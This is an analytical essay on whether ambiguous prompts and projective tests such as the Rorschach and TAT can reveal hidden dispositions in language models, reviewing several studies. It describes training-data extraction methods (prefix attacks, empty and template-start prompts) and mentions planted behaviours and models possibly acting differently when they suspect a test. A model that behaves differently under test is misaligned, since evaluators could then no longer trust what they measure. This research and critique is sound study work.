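# Ambiguous prompts as tests of hidden dispositions in language models, and the lessons of projective testing

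## Projective tests, language models and the claim that links them

In a projective test, an examiner shows a person an ambiguous stimulus, such as an inkblot, and infers the person's traits from their free response. Psychologists developed the best-known projective tests in the first half of the twentieth century, and the tests soon spread well beyond the clinic. *X-Rays of Inner Worlds* (Lemov, 2011) describes an anthropologist who in 1947 gave projective tests to every adult, and every child over five, on a small Pacific atoll. Psychologists have argued for decades over the results of projective tests, and Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, found good support for only a small number of the scores.

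Researchers now do something similar with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some use the old tests. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) showed story pictures to 15 models. Others write ambiguous prompts, which leave the topic, task or role largely unspecified, so that the model must supply them. Because the prompt barely determines the answer, both groups hope the answer will reveal what training put into the model, including hidden dispositions. These are tendencies that the model does not report when asked directly.

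### Three tests as an examiner gives them

The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published his ten inkblots in 1921. Five are black and grey, two add red, and three are in pastel colours. Most American examiners came to follow the Comprehensive System, John Exner's rules and norms for giving and scoring the test, first published in 1974. Meyer and Viglione describe a session under these rules in *An Introduction to Rorschach Assessment*. The examiner sits beside the client, which hides most facial cues, hands over the cards in a fixed order and asks, "What might this be?" The examiner writes down every word of the answer. After the tenth card, the examiner reads each answer back and asks where on the blot the client saw the object and what made it look that way. If the client said "a pretty flower", the examiner asks about "pretty", because colour may have played a part. This second pass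 is for coding the answers and is not supposed to bring out new material.

An average record contains 22 or 23 answers. The examiner codes each one for its place on the blot, the features that prompted it (colour, shading, apparent movement), its fit with the outline and its content, then combines the codes into about 70 summary figures. Examiners also do a lot of interpretation outside the codes. W. W. Norton's *Personality Assessment*, a textbook chapter, describes two people who both saw a butterfly with ripped wings on the first card. One added that the butterfly did not have long to live, which the psychologist Robert McGrath took as a sign of morbid preoccupation. The other worried about white spots that a butterfly should not have, which he took as a sign of overanalysis.

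Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray introduced the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) at Harvard in 1935. One of its 31 cards is blank and the others show people in unclear situations. The person being tested tells a story about each card. In *Uses of the Thematic Apperception Test*, a 1950 talk to psychiatrists, Murray described his clinic's procedure. The patient studies a picture for about 20 seconds, puts it aside, names the main character and talks for about five minutes. The story must have a plot and a definite ending. The examiner gives some encouragement but otherwise stays quiet until the patient has told ten stories and the hour is up. Murray conceded that most of what a patient says is "chaff". To find the rest, he looked for themes that recur at least three times, themes that are rare by published norms, and moments when the patient seems emotionally caught up in the story.

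In a sentence completion test, the examiner supplies the openings and the person finishes the sentences. The Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank has 40 openings, most as short as "I like", each with a single line to fill. Joy (2017), in *Reading Personality*, quotes students who completed "My mind" with "is about to explode" and "is all over the place". A scorer rates each completion as positive, neutral or showing conflict, and the weighted ratings add up to one score for how well adjusted the person is. Few users score it this way. Holaday, Smith and Sherry (2000), in *Sentence Completion Tests*, surveyed members of the Society for Personality Assessment. Of the 39 who answered the question about scoring for adult clients, seven used the published rules, six sometimes did and 26 did not.

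### The projective hypothesis and two senses of projection

Lawrence Frank first used the term "projective technique" in print in 1939 and also supplied the theory. His projective hypothesis holds that people project parts of their personality onto unstructured material when they interpret it, so an interpreter can infer those parts from their answers. In W. W. Norton's strong form of the argument, an inkblot does not look like or mean anything, so the content of the answer must come from the person who gave it.

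Rorschach deliberately made his blots look like things. Meyer and Viglione point out that he retouched them by hand so that they would contain recognisable features. The Comprehensive System labels an object "popular" if at least a third of 9,500 records contained it. Murray was just as open about the influence of his pictures, telling psychiatrists that painting in a gun leaning against a wall would raise the share of stories about murder and suicide. So an answer depends partly on the card and partly on habits that nearly everybody has, and only what remains can distinguish one person from another. The dispute over these tests is mostly about how large that remainder is and whether anyone can identify it.

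The word "projection" has also caused trouble because it covers two quite different claims. Sigmund Freud used it for a defence in which people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits and impulses to others. Lilienfeld and colleagues, relying on a 1978 review, report that most laboratory studies gave little evidence that seeing one's faults in others lowers anxiety or keeps the faults out of awareness. However, *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003) describes two experiments in which researchers told participants that they were high or low in repressed anger, or in dishonesty, and let some of them rate another person on that trait. Participants who were told they were very dishonest, and could then rate someone else, described themselves as especially honest. This suggests that the defence can occur with a trait that an experimenter has just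 brought up, but it doesn't show that an inkblot can reveal a trait nobody has mentioned.

Projective tests do not need Freud's claim, only the milder one, which psychologists call assimilative projection, that a person's traits, needs and experiences affect how they interpret vague things. Hardly anyone disputes this, but temporary states affect interpretation too, which makes it harder for a tester to infer lasting characteristics. In the late 1940s the psychologist David McClelland gave the TAT to hungry undergraduates, and, as Lemov recounts, their hunger affected their stories in a predictable way. An interpreter who did not know they had missed a meal could easily have taken this effect for a sign of something lasting.

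There is also no clear line between projective tests and ordinary questionnaires. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1945 that most tests of both kinds lie on a continuum. A questionnaire item such as "I often have headaches" leaves the reader to decide how often "often" is. Some projective tests, meanwhile, allow few answers. The Szondi test, long discredited, only asks people to choose among photographs of psychiatric patients. Sentence completion falls somewhere between the two, and Joy notes that a stem with a few dominant completions is close to a multiple-choice question. Prompts for language models vary in the same way. "Write something" leaves nearly everything open, "Write a poem about the sea" settles the form and the subject, and a yes-or-no question leaves only one word to choose. It makes more sense to ask how much a prompt leaves open, and about what, than to ask whether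 it counts as projective.

### What a language model brings to a vague prompt

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example conversations and reward answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. This changes the probabilities again, sometimes greatly, so the assistant's output need not resemble an average of the pretraining text.

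To write an answer, the software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is sampling. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours the most likely tokens. Except at the lowest temperatures, the same prompt can produce a different answer on every run, even though the model has not changed.

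Chat software adds text to the prompt that users do not normally see. It wraps each message in a chat template, formatting that marks who is speaking, and often puts instructions from the developer in front. Even when a user sends an empty message, the model therefore still receives markers showing that the user's turn has ended and the assistant's turn has begun, which strongly suggest what sort of text should follow.

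A disposition here means a tendency to produce certain outputs under certain conditions, and the term does not imply feelings or awareness. For a language model, this tendency can be defined exactly as the probability distribution over outputs, given the prompt, the template and the sampling settings. If 300 of 1,000 fresh requests for a story produce one set in a lighthouse, the model's probability of producing a lighthouse story under that request is about 30 percent, give or take three percentage points. A researcher could learn almost nothing about that probability from a single story.

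Testing models has an advantage over testing people, because a model can start afresh as often as the researcher likes, while a person who sees the same inkblot again remembers the last time. Dzega and colleagues used seven pictures and three wordings of the instructions. They ran each combination three times, always in a new conversation, which produced 63 stories per model.

The mild sense of projection applies easily to models. When the prompt and the template leave the output open, only the weights and the random draw can determine it, and training set the weights. This claim is weak because it is true by construction, and we cannot tell from it which part of training produced a given answer. A story about a lighthouse could come from web text that every developer uses, from habits that later training gives to most assistants, or from something peculiar to this one model, which is usually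 what a researcher is looking for.

### Three conclusions from the same answer

A model told to write whatever it likes might keep producing chess problems. One observer might conclude that its training text contained a lot of chess, another might expect chess to turn up in its other work, and a third might say that the model likes chess. These claims require different evidence, but people switch between them without noticing.

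The claim about training text can be checked definitively against the developer's records. Inferring the training text from the output can still go wrong, since a small amount of later training may make something that was rare in the text common in the output. Because commercial records are secret, researchers train a model themselves. Sometimes they deliberately give it a disposition, called a planted behaviour, so that they know the right answer in advance.

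To test the claim about behaviour, a researcher gives the model other tasks and counts how often the behaviour appears. How hard this is depends on whether the original answer serves as a sample, meaning an instance of the behaviour of interest, or a sign, meaning a response that the tester takes to indicate some other trait. The Rorschach uses both. Meyer and Viglione describe scores for disordered thinking that count illogical combinations, such as two chickens lifting weights. These answers are samples because the odd reasoning in them is itself the thing of interest. The link between shading in the ink and anxiety is much less obvious, and clinicians first proposed it from experience. Similarly, a chess problem is a sample of the model's habit of writing chess problems, but taking it as a sign of competitiveness requires further evidence.

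The claim about liking cannot be checked in a comparable way. There is no record of what a model wants and no agreed way to measure it, and asking the model only produces more text from the same system. The wording of test results can hide this. Dzega and colleagues scored their stories on a clinical scale with headings such as self-esteem, and they add that models acquire psychological traits only "metaphorically speaking". Strictly, the scores describe the stories. Open-ended answers can be tested as evidence about training and behaviour, but they do not help settle questions about wants and feelings.

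### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists developed much of their vocabulary for judging tests with projective methods in mind. "Construct validity" is now a standard term for whether a test measures the trait it claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) recall that the idea first came up when a committee considered how its recommendations would apply to projective techniques. Five terms matter most here, and the example of a man who forecasts rain from his aching knee can illustrate them all.

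- **Reliability** is the consistency of a measurement across occasions, items, wordings or scorers: the knee should give the same verdict at nine o'clock as at five past.
- A **criterion** is the independent fact or behaviour against which someone checks a score, in this case whether rain fell.
- **Validity** is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, here that an ache means rain.
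- **Incremental validity** is what a test adds to information that is already available or cheaper to get, so the knee has none if the man could do as well by reading the newspaper forecast.
- The **base rate** is how common a trait or response is in the population under test, or how often it rains where the man lives.

A test's reliability limits its validity, because a score's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with a criterion at no more than 0.70.

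The base rate is the term people most often forget. Suppose the knee aches before 80 percent of wet days and 20 percent of dry ones. Where half of all days are wet, rain follows 80 percent of aches. In a desert town where it rains one day in twenty, rain follows only about 17 percent of aches, because the many dry days produce far more false alarms than the few wet days produce correct predictions. Lilienfeld and colleagues complain that much research on psychological tests, including projective ones, often compares equal numbers of people with and without a problem, and that clinicians then use the scores where the problem is rare.

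## What a model writes when the prompt says almost nothing

A language model's next word depends on what kind of document the text so far seems to come from. After "Once upon a time" most of the probability goes to fiction, and after "import numpy" it goes to code. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built a theory on this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They imagined a collection of documents, each generated from a hidden concept such as "short biography". A model that has learned such a collection perfectly acts as if it weighs how well each concept fits the prompt and mixes their continuations accordingly. Their proofs cover artificial text and prompts made up of solved examples, so they don't establish that a commercial chatbot works this way, but the theory is still a good guide to how models respond to vague prompts.

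Write x for the prompt, y for the output and z for a kind of text. Then, with the sum running over all kinds:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | z, x)

P(z | x) is proportional to P(z) × P(x | z)

P(z) is the prior, the weight that training gave each kind of text before the model sees a prompt. P(x | z) is the likelihood, how often text of that kind begins with the prompt. A request for a sonnet about Lisbon is so improbable under most kinds of text that the priors hardly matter, and nearly every model will answer with a sonnet. If a prompt fits every kind equally well, the likelihoods cancel out and the priors alone determine what the model writes, which is the argument for using vague prompts to study training.

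But very few prompts fit every kind of text equally well. Suppose a model has learned only three kinds of text, and someone gives it the single word "Actually,".

| Kind of text | Prior | Likelihood of "Actually," | Prior × likelihood | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 10% |
| Fiction | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 8% |
| Chat | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.0040 | 82% |

Code makes up half of this model's prior but only a tenth of its output, because programs rarely start with "Actually,". The prompt names no topic, but it makes conversation much more likely. A researcher who knew how often each kind of text opens with that word could divide out those likelihoods and recover the priors. For a commercial model, the likelihoods would have to come from a corpus that outsiders cannot see.

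### Pull in pictures and in prompts

Users of the TAT know that each card tends to draw out certain kinds of story, and they choose cards accordingly. *Integration Between Cerebral Hemispheres Contributes to Defense Mechanisms* analyses stories that 57 people told about six cards, chosen for their potential to bring out social inference and emotional expression. Another team used five of those cards in *Understanding Social Communication Differences in Autism Spectrum Disorder and First-Degree Relatives*, which describes the test's images as ambiguous and emotionally evocative. An emotional story about one of these cards is therefore weak evidence that the storyteller is emotional.

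A prompt's wording can affect what a model talks about even when the prompt offers a free choice. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), researchers invited several Claude models to talk about anything they wanted. They also asked what the models would most like to discuss if they could "select anything", or if they had "complete freedom". Some themes recurred under all three wordings, but the two questions gave results more similar to each other than to those from the open invitation. Still, one model brought up AI much more often when it could "select anything" than when it had "complete freedom", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

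### What sixteen models wrote

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tried to weaken the pull by using 36 prompts, none of which names a topic. They wrote six in each of six styles: conversational openers ("Actually,"), reasoning phrases ("Let's break this down."), statements ("I want to talk about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), academic openings ("This article presents") and bare punctuation. They gave these to 16 open-weight models: two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek, five from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. All 16 had been through assistant training, but Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, so each model continued the prompt, for up to 4,096 tokens. They collected 16,000 texts per model, 256,000 in all. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then labelled each text with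 a topic and a narrower subtopic.

The model families differed a lot in what they wrote about. Programming made up 27.1 percent of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics 24.6 percent. The two topics together made up 22.7 percent of Qwen's output and 19.9 percent of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote the least technical text, and its most common topic was literature, at 9.1 percent. Religion accounted for 4.6 percent of DeepSeek's output and less than 0.05 percent of GPT-OSS's. Qwen produced a large cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. Within programming, GPT-OSS wrote mostly about algorithms, while Llama and Qwen favoured Python and DeepSeek favoured Fortran. Claude Opus 4.5, used as a judge, rated 68.2 percent of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6 percent of Llama's.

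Models running without a template sometimes get stuck in a loop. Kwon and Zou called an output degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and filled at least 5 percent of the text. This happened in 6.8 percent of samples, ranging from 1.9 percent for DeepSeek to 10.3 percent for Qwen, and the loop nearly always continued to the token limit. They removed the loops before labelling topics and examined them separately. Three formatting fragments, such as an empty code block, made up almost 60 percent of GPT-OSS's repeated phrases. Polite phrases such as "let me know" appeared in more than a quarter of the degenerate samples from both GPT-OSS and Qwen. Some loops contained links to personal social media accounts. Most were invented, but one Llama sample gave working addresses for a Facebook and an Instagram account.

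The differences between families held up well when Kwon and Zou had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 relabel about 33,000 of the texts. Judge models make errors, and all three labellers agreed on only 63 percent of the texts, but each put more than half of GPT-OSS's output in mathematics and programming. A simple classifier also identified the family behind a single text 80.4 percent of the time. It identified the exact model only 49.6 percent of the time, mostly because it confused versions that differ in size.

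Kwon and Zou also checked whether their results depended on the choice of prompts. They randomly split the 36 prompts into halves ten times and compared the topics each half produced. The average difference was 0.06 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). But each half contained three prompts in every style, so this comparison could not show any effect of style. When they compared the styles directly, the topics differed. Mathematics and programming ranked at or near the top after conversational openers, reasoning phrases and punctuation, whereas academic openings produced more medicine and biology. The figure of 27.1 percent therefore applies to GPT-OSS with this particular set of prompts, and a set with more academic openings would probably have given a different one.

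Kwon and Zou also warn against treating topic shares as a measure of skill. Less than 0.2 percent of GPT-OSS's output was about law, the lowest share of any family, but they say it does not necessarily perform worse on legal benchmarks. Their evidence is thin, since they report no scores and the benchmark paper they cite came out in 2023, two years before GPT-OSS. The mixture formula supports the claim better. A legal question is very improbable under anything except legal text, so even a tiny prior for law is enough for the model to continue with legal text. The quality of the answer then depends on P(y | z, x), which topic shares do not measure.

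### From the output back to the training data

Kwon and Zou offer guesses about how these topic shares relate to each developer's training data, but they did not test these guesses against training records. They hypothesise that Qwen's exam questions reflect heavy use of exam material in training. They also suggest that mathematics and programming, which rank among the top five topics for every family, may take up a large part of the training data. In one DeepSeek loop, they found a mathematics problem labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt". They say DeepSeek might have memorised a training example that came from ChatGPT, or it might have made up an example in that format.

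A rough check on Llama counts against the idea that a model's output mirrors its training data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), about 25 percent of the pretraining tokens were mathematics and reasoning and 17 percent were code, so about 42 percent were technical text. Yet the Llama family wrote the least technical text of the model families compared. The comparison between training and output is loose because these categories are broad. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which grades developers on what they disclose about pretraining, does not accept the Llama 3 paper's four-way split as a full account of the corpus.

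*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) provides a much better check, using only models whose entire training text is public. Comma is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is a copy of Comma with some further training, two-thirds of it on a Danish collection called Dynaword. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and was trained on Dolma 3, a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. All three are base models, meaning they have had no assistant training.

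Barmina and colleagues gave each model five kinds of input: only the marker that starts a document, one common word such as "The", an everyday sentence, a sentence from an unseen source that resembled the training data, and the first 50 tokens of a real training document. The last is a prefix attack, a standard way to make a model reproduce memorised text. They removed every test sentence that appeared word for word in the training text, then sampled 10,000 outputs per condition and searched the full corpus for matching passages. Short passages can match by chance, so the most informative figure is the share of outputs that contain at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

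| Model and corpus searched | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Prefix attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

In three of the four rows, models given no prompt reproduced about as much training text as they did under a prefix attack, or more. They reproduced far less when prompted with ordinary sentences. Most of the long matches were boilerplate that occurs many times in the corpus, such as software licences, coding exercises and page templates, or, in DFM Decoder's case, standard notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers. But Comma also reproduced passages that occur only once in its corpus, in 6.6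 percent of outputs without a prompt and 5.1 percent under attack. Near-empty prompts therefore do elicit training text, and a long verbatim match is excellent evidence that the passage was in the corpus.

The same data show that estimating OLMo 3's training mix from its unprompted output would overstate the share of code several times over. Barmina and colleagues used a simple rule to flag outputs that looked like code. It flagged 82.3 percent of what OLMo 3 wrote with no prompt, 10.9 percent of what it wrote after one common word and 16.0 percent of its continuations of real training documents. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), puts code at 6.89 percent of the pretraining tokens, or about 14 percent of the documents, and at roughly 20 percent of the tokens in a short later stage called midtraining. The rule is crude, since it also catches tables and formulas, but that cannot explain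 why a single "The" or "And" removed most of the code.

With Comma the error went the other way. The rule flagged 29.2 percent of its unprompted output and 47.1 percent of its continuations of training documents. DFM Decoder wrote mostly Danish when given no prompt, although Danish made up only about 20 billion of the roughly 2 trillion tokens it was trained on, or 1 percent. Those tokens came at the end of its training. Because its unprompted output was mostly Danish, it reproduced little of Common Pile, but a single English word as a prompt brought back much of the English text.

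Recent training is one cause of distortion, and sampling settings could be another. Barmina and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power of 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to one. This favors tokens that are already common. If 14 percent of documents were code, all beginning with the same token, and the other 86 percent were split evenly among 1,000 other opening tokens, the share of outputs that begin as code would rise from 14 to 59 percent at this temperature. Barmina and colleagues did not test whether something like this happened with OLMo 3, but kinds of text that tend to open the same way will generally be overrepresented at low temperatures.

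### What the chat template changes

Barmina and colleagues caution against applying their results to models with assistant training, the only type that Kwon and Zou tested. The chat template matters a great deal for such models because developers usually introduce it only in the later stages of training. In the mixture formula, the template is part of the prompt x, and it is much more likely to occur in assistant conversations than in anything else.

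Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used nearly empty prompts to draw out data from later stages of training. They gave OLMo 2 13B the start of its chat template, up to the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it write both the user's message and the reply. They then searched the public assistant-training data for the example closest in meaning to each output. The average similarity score was 0.892, modestly higher than the 0.857 when the model received only the start-of-document marker. Some outputs were near copies of real examples, including an arithmetic problem that differed from the original only in details such as the wrong answers it offered.

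Barbero and colleagues also filtered about 930,000 of these outputs and used them to train a smaller OLMo 2 model. It did about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, but was clearly worse at following instructions. Here too, some training examples came out far more readily than others, especially when similar text had also appeared in earlier stages of training.

In ordinary use, the model receives the complete template, and vague prompts produce much duller results. Kwon and Zou report that a model given "Let's think step by step." as a user message often just asks what the user would like to think through. They also had 14 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Some of the sameness of chatbots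 therefore comes from the template, and the weights can still produce more variety.

So the template partly determines which system is being tested. With the template, the results describe the assistant that people use, and its request for clarification is a real finding about it. Removing the template lets researchers see more of what the weights contain, and auditors have used plain text completion this way to look for planted behaviours. But this does not restore the base model, because later training has changed the weights. The polite phrases in Kwon and Zou's loops look like traces of that training. Their topic shares describe assistant models running in a format that few users will encounter, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to pretraining alone.

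Outsiders who study commercial chatbots usually cannot leave out the chat template, because the service adds it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) explains that ChatGPT therefore responds to a piece of text as one side of a conversation, even when a researcher wants it to continue the text. Barbero and colleagues limit their method to open models because users of a closed service would have to imitate the template's hidden markers. A vague prompt to a commercial chatbot therefore tests the assistant together with any instructions the developer has placed before the conversation.

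## Inkblots and story pictures shown to models

Tests designed for people have a scoring system and decades of human results, which a bare prompt like "Actually," lacks. In principle, a researcher can show a model the same picture that a patient sees, score both stories by the same rules and compare the results. Two teams have tried this with the TAT and one with the Rorschach. *GenPT* (2026) combines story pictures, inkblots and sentence completion.

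### Fifteen models tell stories

Dzega and colleagues collected 945 stories from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and scored the stories on the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale (SCORS-G), which rates a story from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. "Object relations" is a psychoanalytic term for how a person pictures themselves and others. A high score for social causality means the story makes clear why people act as they do. A high score for aggression means the characters manage their aggression well, so a violent story usually scores low.

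In *Card pull effects of the Thematic Apperception Test*, Ridenour, Lewis and colleagues (2021) applied the same scale to stories from 158 psychiatric patients in long-term residential treatment. They also list the scale's default scores, which raters give when a story does not touch on a theme.

| Dimension | Default score | Patients' average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social causality | none listed | 2.95 | 6.23 to 6.36 |
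| Complexity of characters | none listed | 2.92 | 6.23 to 6.36 |
| Coherence of identity | 5 | 4.50 | 6.23 to 6.36 |
| Emotional tone | 4 | 3.38 | 5.96 to 5.98 |
| Investment in relationships | 2 | 2.74 | 5.96 to 5.98 |
| Moral standards | 4 | 3.67 | 4.92 to 5.54 |
| Self-esteem | 4 | 3.69 | 4.92 to 5.54 |
| Aggression | 4 | 3.54 | 4.92 to 5.54 |

The comparison is rough, because people scored the patients' stories and models scored the models' stories, and the two studies had only five cards in common. But it casts doubt on one of the main findings of Dzega and colleagues, that models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression". The models' lowest averages are well above the patients' and also above those of healthy students. Weber (2019) reviews two sets of student norms and gives averages between 2.78 and 4.64 across the dimensions. The models' aggression scores are low only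 compared with their scores on other dimensions.

The default scores may explain much of that gap. If half of a model's stories contained no aggression and scored 4, and the other half scored 6 for handling it well, the average would be 5, which is about what the models got. Moral standards and self-esteem have the same default and were also among the three lowest scores. Emotional tone has the same default too, but the usual TAT instructions ask what the characters are feeling, so stories will rarely leave emotion out. Dzega and colleagues do not report how many of their ratings were defaults. This matters because Stein, Calderon and colleagues (2020), in *When's a story a story?*, found that scores for aggression, self-esteem, morality and identity become harder to interpret once more than about a quarter of the ratings are defaults.

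Even in people, an average aggression score gives little information about the storyteller. Ridenour and colleagues had two raters score the same 51 patients, then analyzed the sources of variation in the scores. Differences between patients that held across cards accounted for 32 percent of the variation in complexity and 27 percent in social causality, but only 1 percent in aggression. Nearly half of the variation in aggression depended on the combination of patient and card.

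### Bigger models and better stories

The high scores are easier to explain, because TAT instructions ask for what led up to the scene, what is happening, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. A model that follows these instructions will supply motives, thoughts, feelings and a chain of causes, which are most of what raises scores on the scales for complexity and social causality. Both Weber and Dzega's team note that these two scales correlate with intelligence tests in people.

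The overall averages also seem to measure general ability. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 6.7, and the three Llama models had the lowest, at 5.1 to 5.5. Dzega and colleagues link this to the tendency of larger, more capable models to write richer and more coherent stories.

However, they go too far in claiming that newer and larger models consistently beat older or smaller ones in the same family. Only the Gemini family fits that pattern. The small and fairly old gpt-4o-mini scored 5.9, ahead of gpt-4.1 at 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (6.2) beat its successor, Claude Sonnet 4 (6.0), and Llama 4 Scout (5.5) beat the larger Llama 4 Maverick (5.2). I would expect a test of narrative skill to produce roughly this ranking, with some disorder in the middle. A personality test could produce it only if personality happened to improve with model capability.

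### Avoidance or inability

Dzega and colleagues suggest that models score lower on aggression, self-esteem and morality because developers train them to avoid hostile content, or because the models detect a test and give socially desirable answers. They admit that they cannot distinguish either explanation from an inability to write about such conflict, because they never ran the test without the pressure to avoid it. A model trained to avoid hostile content should write mild fiction for everyone, while a model that reacts to being tested should do so only when it suspects a test.

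Card 13MF shows a young man with his face buried in his arm and a woman lying in bed behind him. Ridenour's patients told stories of partner violence, murder and suicide about it, and their average score was lower on this card than on any other. The models scored comparatively well on it, and Dzega and colleagues describe the scene as fairly neutral or balanced. Ridenour and colleagues remark that a love story about this card might raise the question of whether the teller is avoiding troubling thoughts. Some models do avoid such material when rating stories, since a few declined to score two human stories, about cards 12M and 13MF, that involved physical intimacy and potential violence. But a high score on 13MF could also come from a model that knows how to write a dark story and defaults to a hopeful one, or from one that writes dark stories badly. Asking each model for a story in which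 the man has killed the woman would help distinguish these two explanations.

Nobody can tell from the scores what the stories contained, and Dzega and colleagues did not analyse the texts. An average near 5 could come from many stories without aggression or from a mix of well-handled and badly handled violence.

### How well the scoring models did

Having experts read 945 stories was impractical, so Dzega and colleagues looked for models to score them. They tested candidates on 90 stories from the scale's guidelines, using the average of the scores that two to eight trained people had given each story. The four models they chose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, were off by 0.59 to 0.66 points on average. Their rank correlation with the human scores was 0.60 to 0.68, where 1 would mean that the model and the humans ranked the stories in the same order.

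This is probably closer to "acceptable" than to "excellent", the word Dzega and colleagues use. Siefert, Dauphin and colleagues (2026), in *From free association to free parameters*, gave five small models a short summary of the rules and had them rate emotional tone. Their pooled ratings had an average error of 0.66 and an agreement with experts of 0.69, where researchers using this scale expect at least 0.60. After the models were trained on about 1,600 expert-rated stories, the error fell to 0.29 and the agreement rose to 0.91. For investment in relationships, the untrained models' agreement with experts was only 0.33, so a model that rates one dimension well may rate another badly.

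All four scoring models also took the test. They do not seem to have simply favoured themselves, since two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, received middling or low scores. Dzega and colleagues checked the scorers only on the guidelines' stories and report no human scores for any model's story, which is a larger gap in the evidence. If the scorers give polished prose higher scores, averaging over hundreds of stories will not remove that bias.

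### An earlier attempt with thirty cards

Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, showed 30 of the TAT's 31 cards to GPT-4o and Alibaba's QvQ 72B. In the paper's sample story from GPT-4o, two sisters creep towards a cove with a journal from their father's locked drawer. Llama 3.1 405B evaluated the stories, and OpenAI's o1 turned the results into a "psychological report".

GPT-4o mostly scored between 3 and 5, and QvQ mostly 3 or 4. These scores are far below those in the later study, where even gpt-4o-mini averaged 5.9. The gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst of Dzega's 15 models, so the choice of cards, scorer and rules may matter as much as the choice of model. The rules certainly differed, since Kundu and Goswami's printed criteria run only from 1 to 5, although they report some scores of 6.

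They interpret QvQ's near-constant 4 for aggression as a sign of "managed or neutral" depictions, but under the usual rules a story with no aggression also gets a 4. They go further with identity, saying that middling scores parallel the claim that language models cannot plan for the long term. The identity scale measures how coherent fictional characters seem, which is poor evidence about planning.

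### Three chatbots and ten inkblots

Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, gave the full Rorschach to GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through their public chat interfaces. They asked the standard question, went through the answers a second time as usual, and coded the responses with the Comprehensive System.

In pilot runs, Grok 3 and Gemini sometimes named nothing the researchers could code, so the researchers used a fallback prompt for these two. It began "Please respond as a human test-taker" and asked what the picture brought to mind. Each model took the test once.

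| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | standard | fallback | fallback |
| Answers | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Used the whole blot | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Saw human movement | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Based on colour alone | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Had human-related content | 7 | 5 | 4 |

All three models gave fewer answers than the 22 or 23 in an average human record. GPT-4o reported more human movement, but because its prompt was different, it is impossible to say whether the cause was its training or the prompt. Grok 3 and Gemini received the same prompt, yet one nearly always used the whole blot while the other usually picked out a part. Csigó and Cserey ran only one session with each model, so they could not measure how much either varies between runs.

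Grok 3's response to the second card mentioned "artsy projects we did in school", with paint splashed on folded paper. The researchers had asked the model to answer as a human and to say what the picture reminded it of, so an invented memory was a reasonable way to comply. That explanation does not apply to GPT-4o, which received the standard question and still mentioned monster shapes from childhood stories. Csigó and Cserey treat both remarks as storytelling rather than memory.

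The results also show how much an interpreter can add. The two researchers write that the answers would suggest suspicion of others and narcissistic fantasies of power if a patient had given them, partly because GPT-4o and Grok 3 often saw masks and costumes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which they asked to analyse the same transcripts, described the models as harmonious and well regulated. But Claude's analysis was not very reliable, since it miscounted GPT-4o's answers and gave no total for Gemini's. The human coding has a weakness too, because the researchers settled it by consensus and did not measure how often they would have agreed independently.

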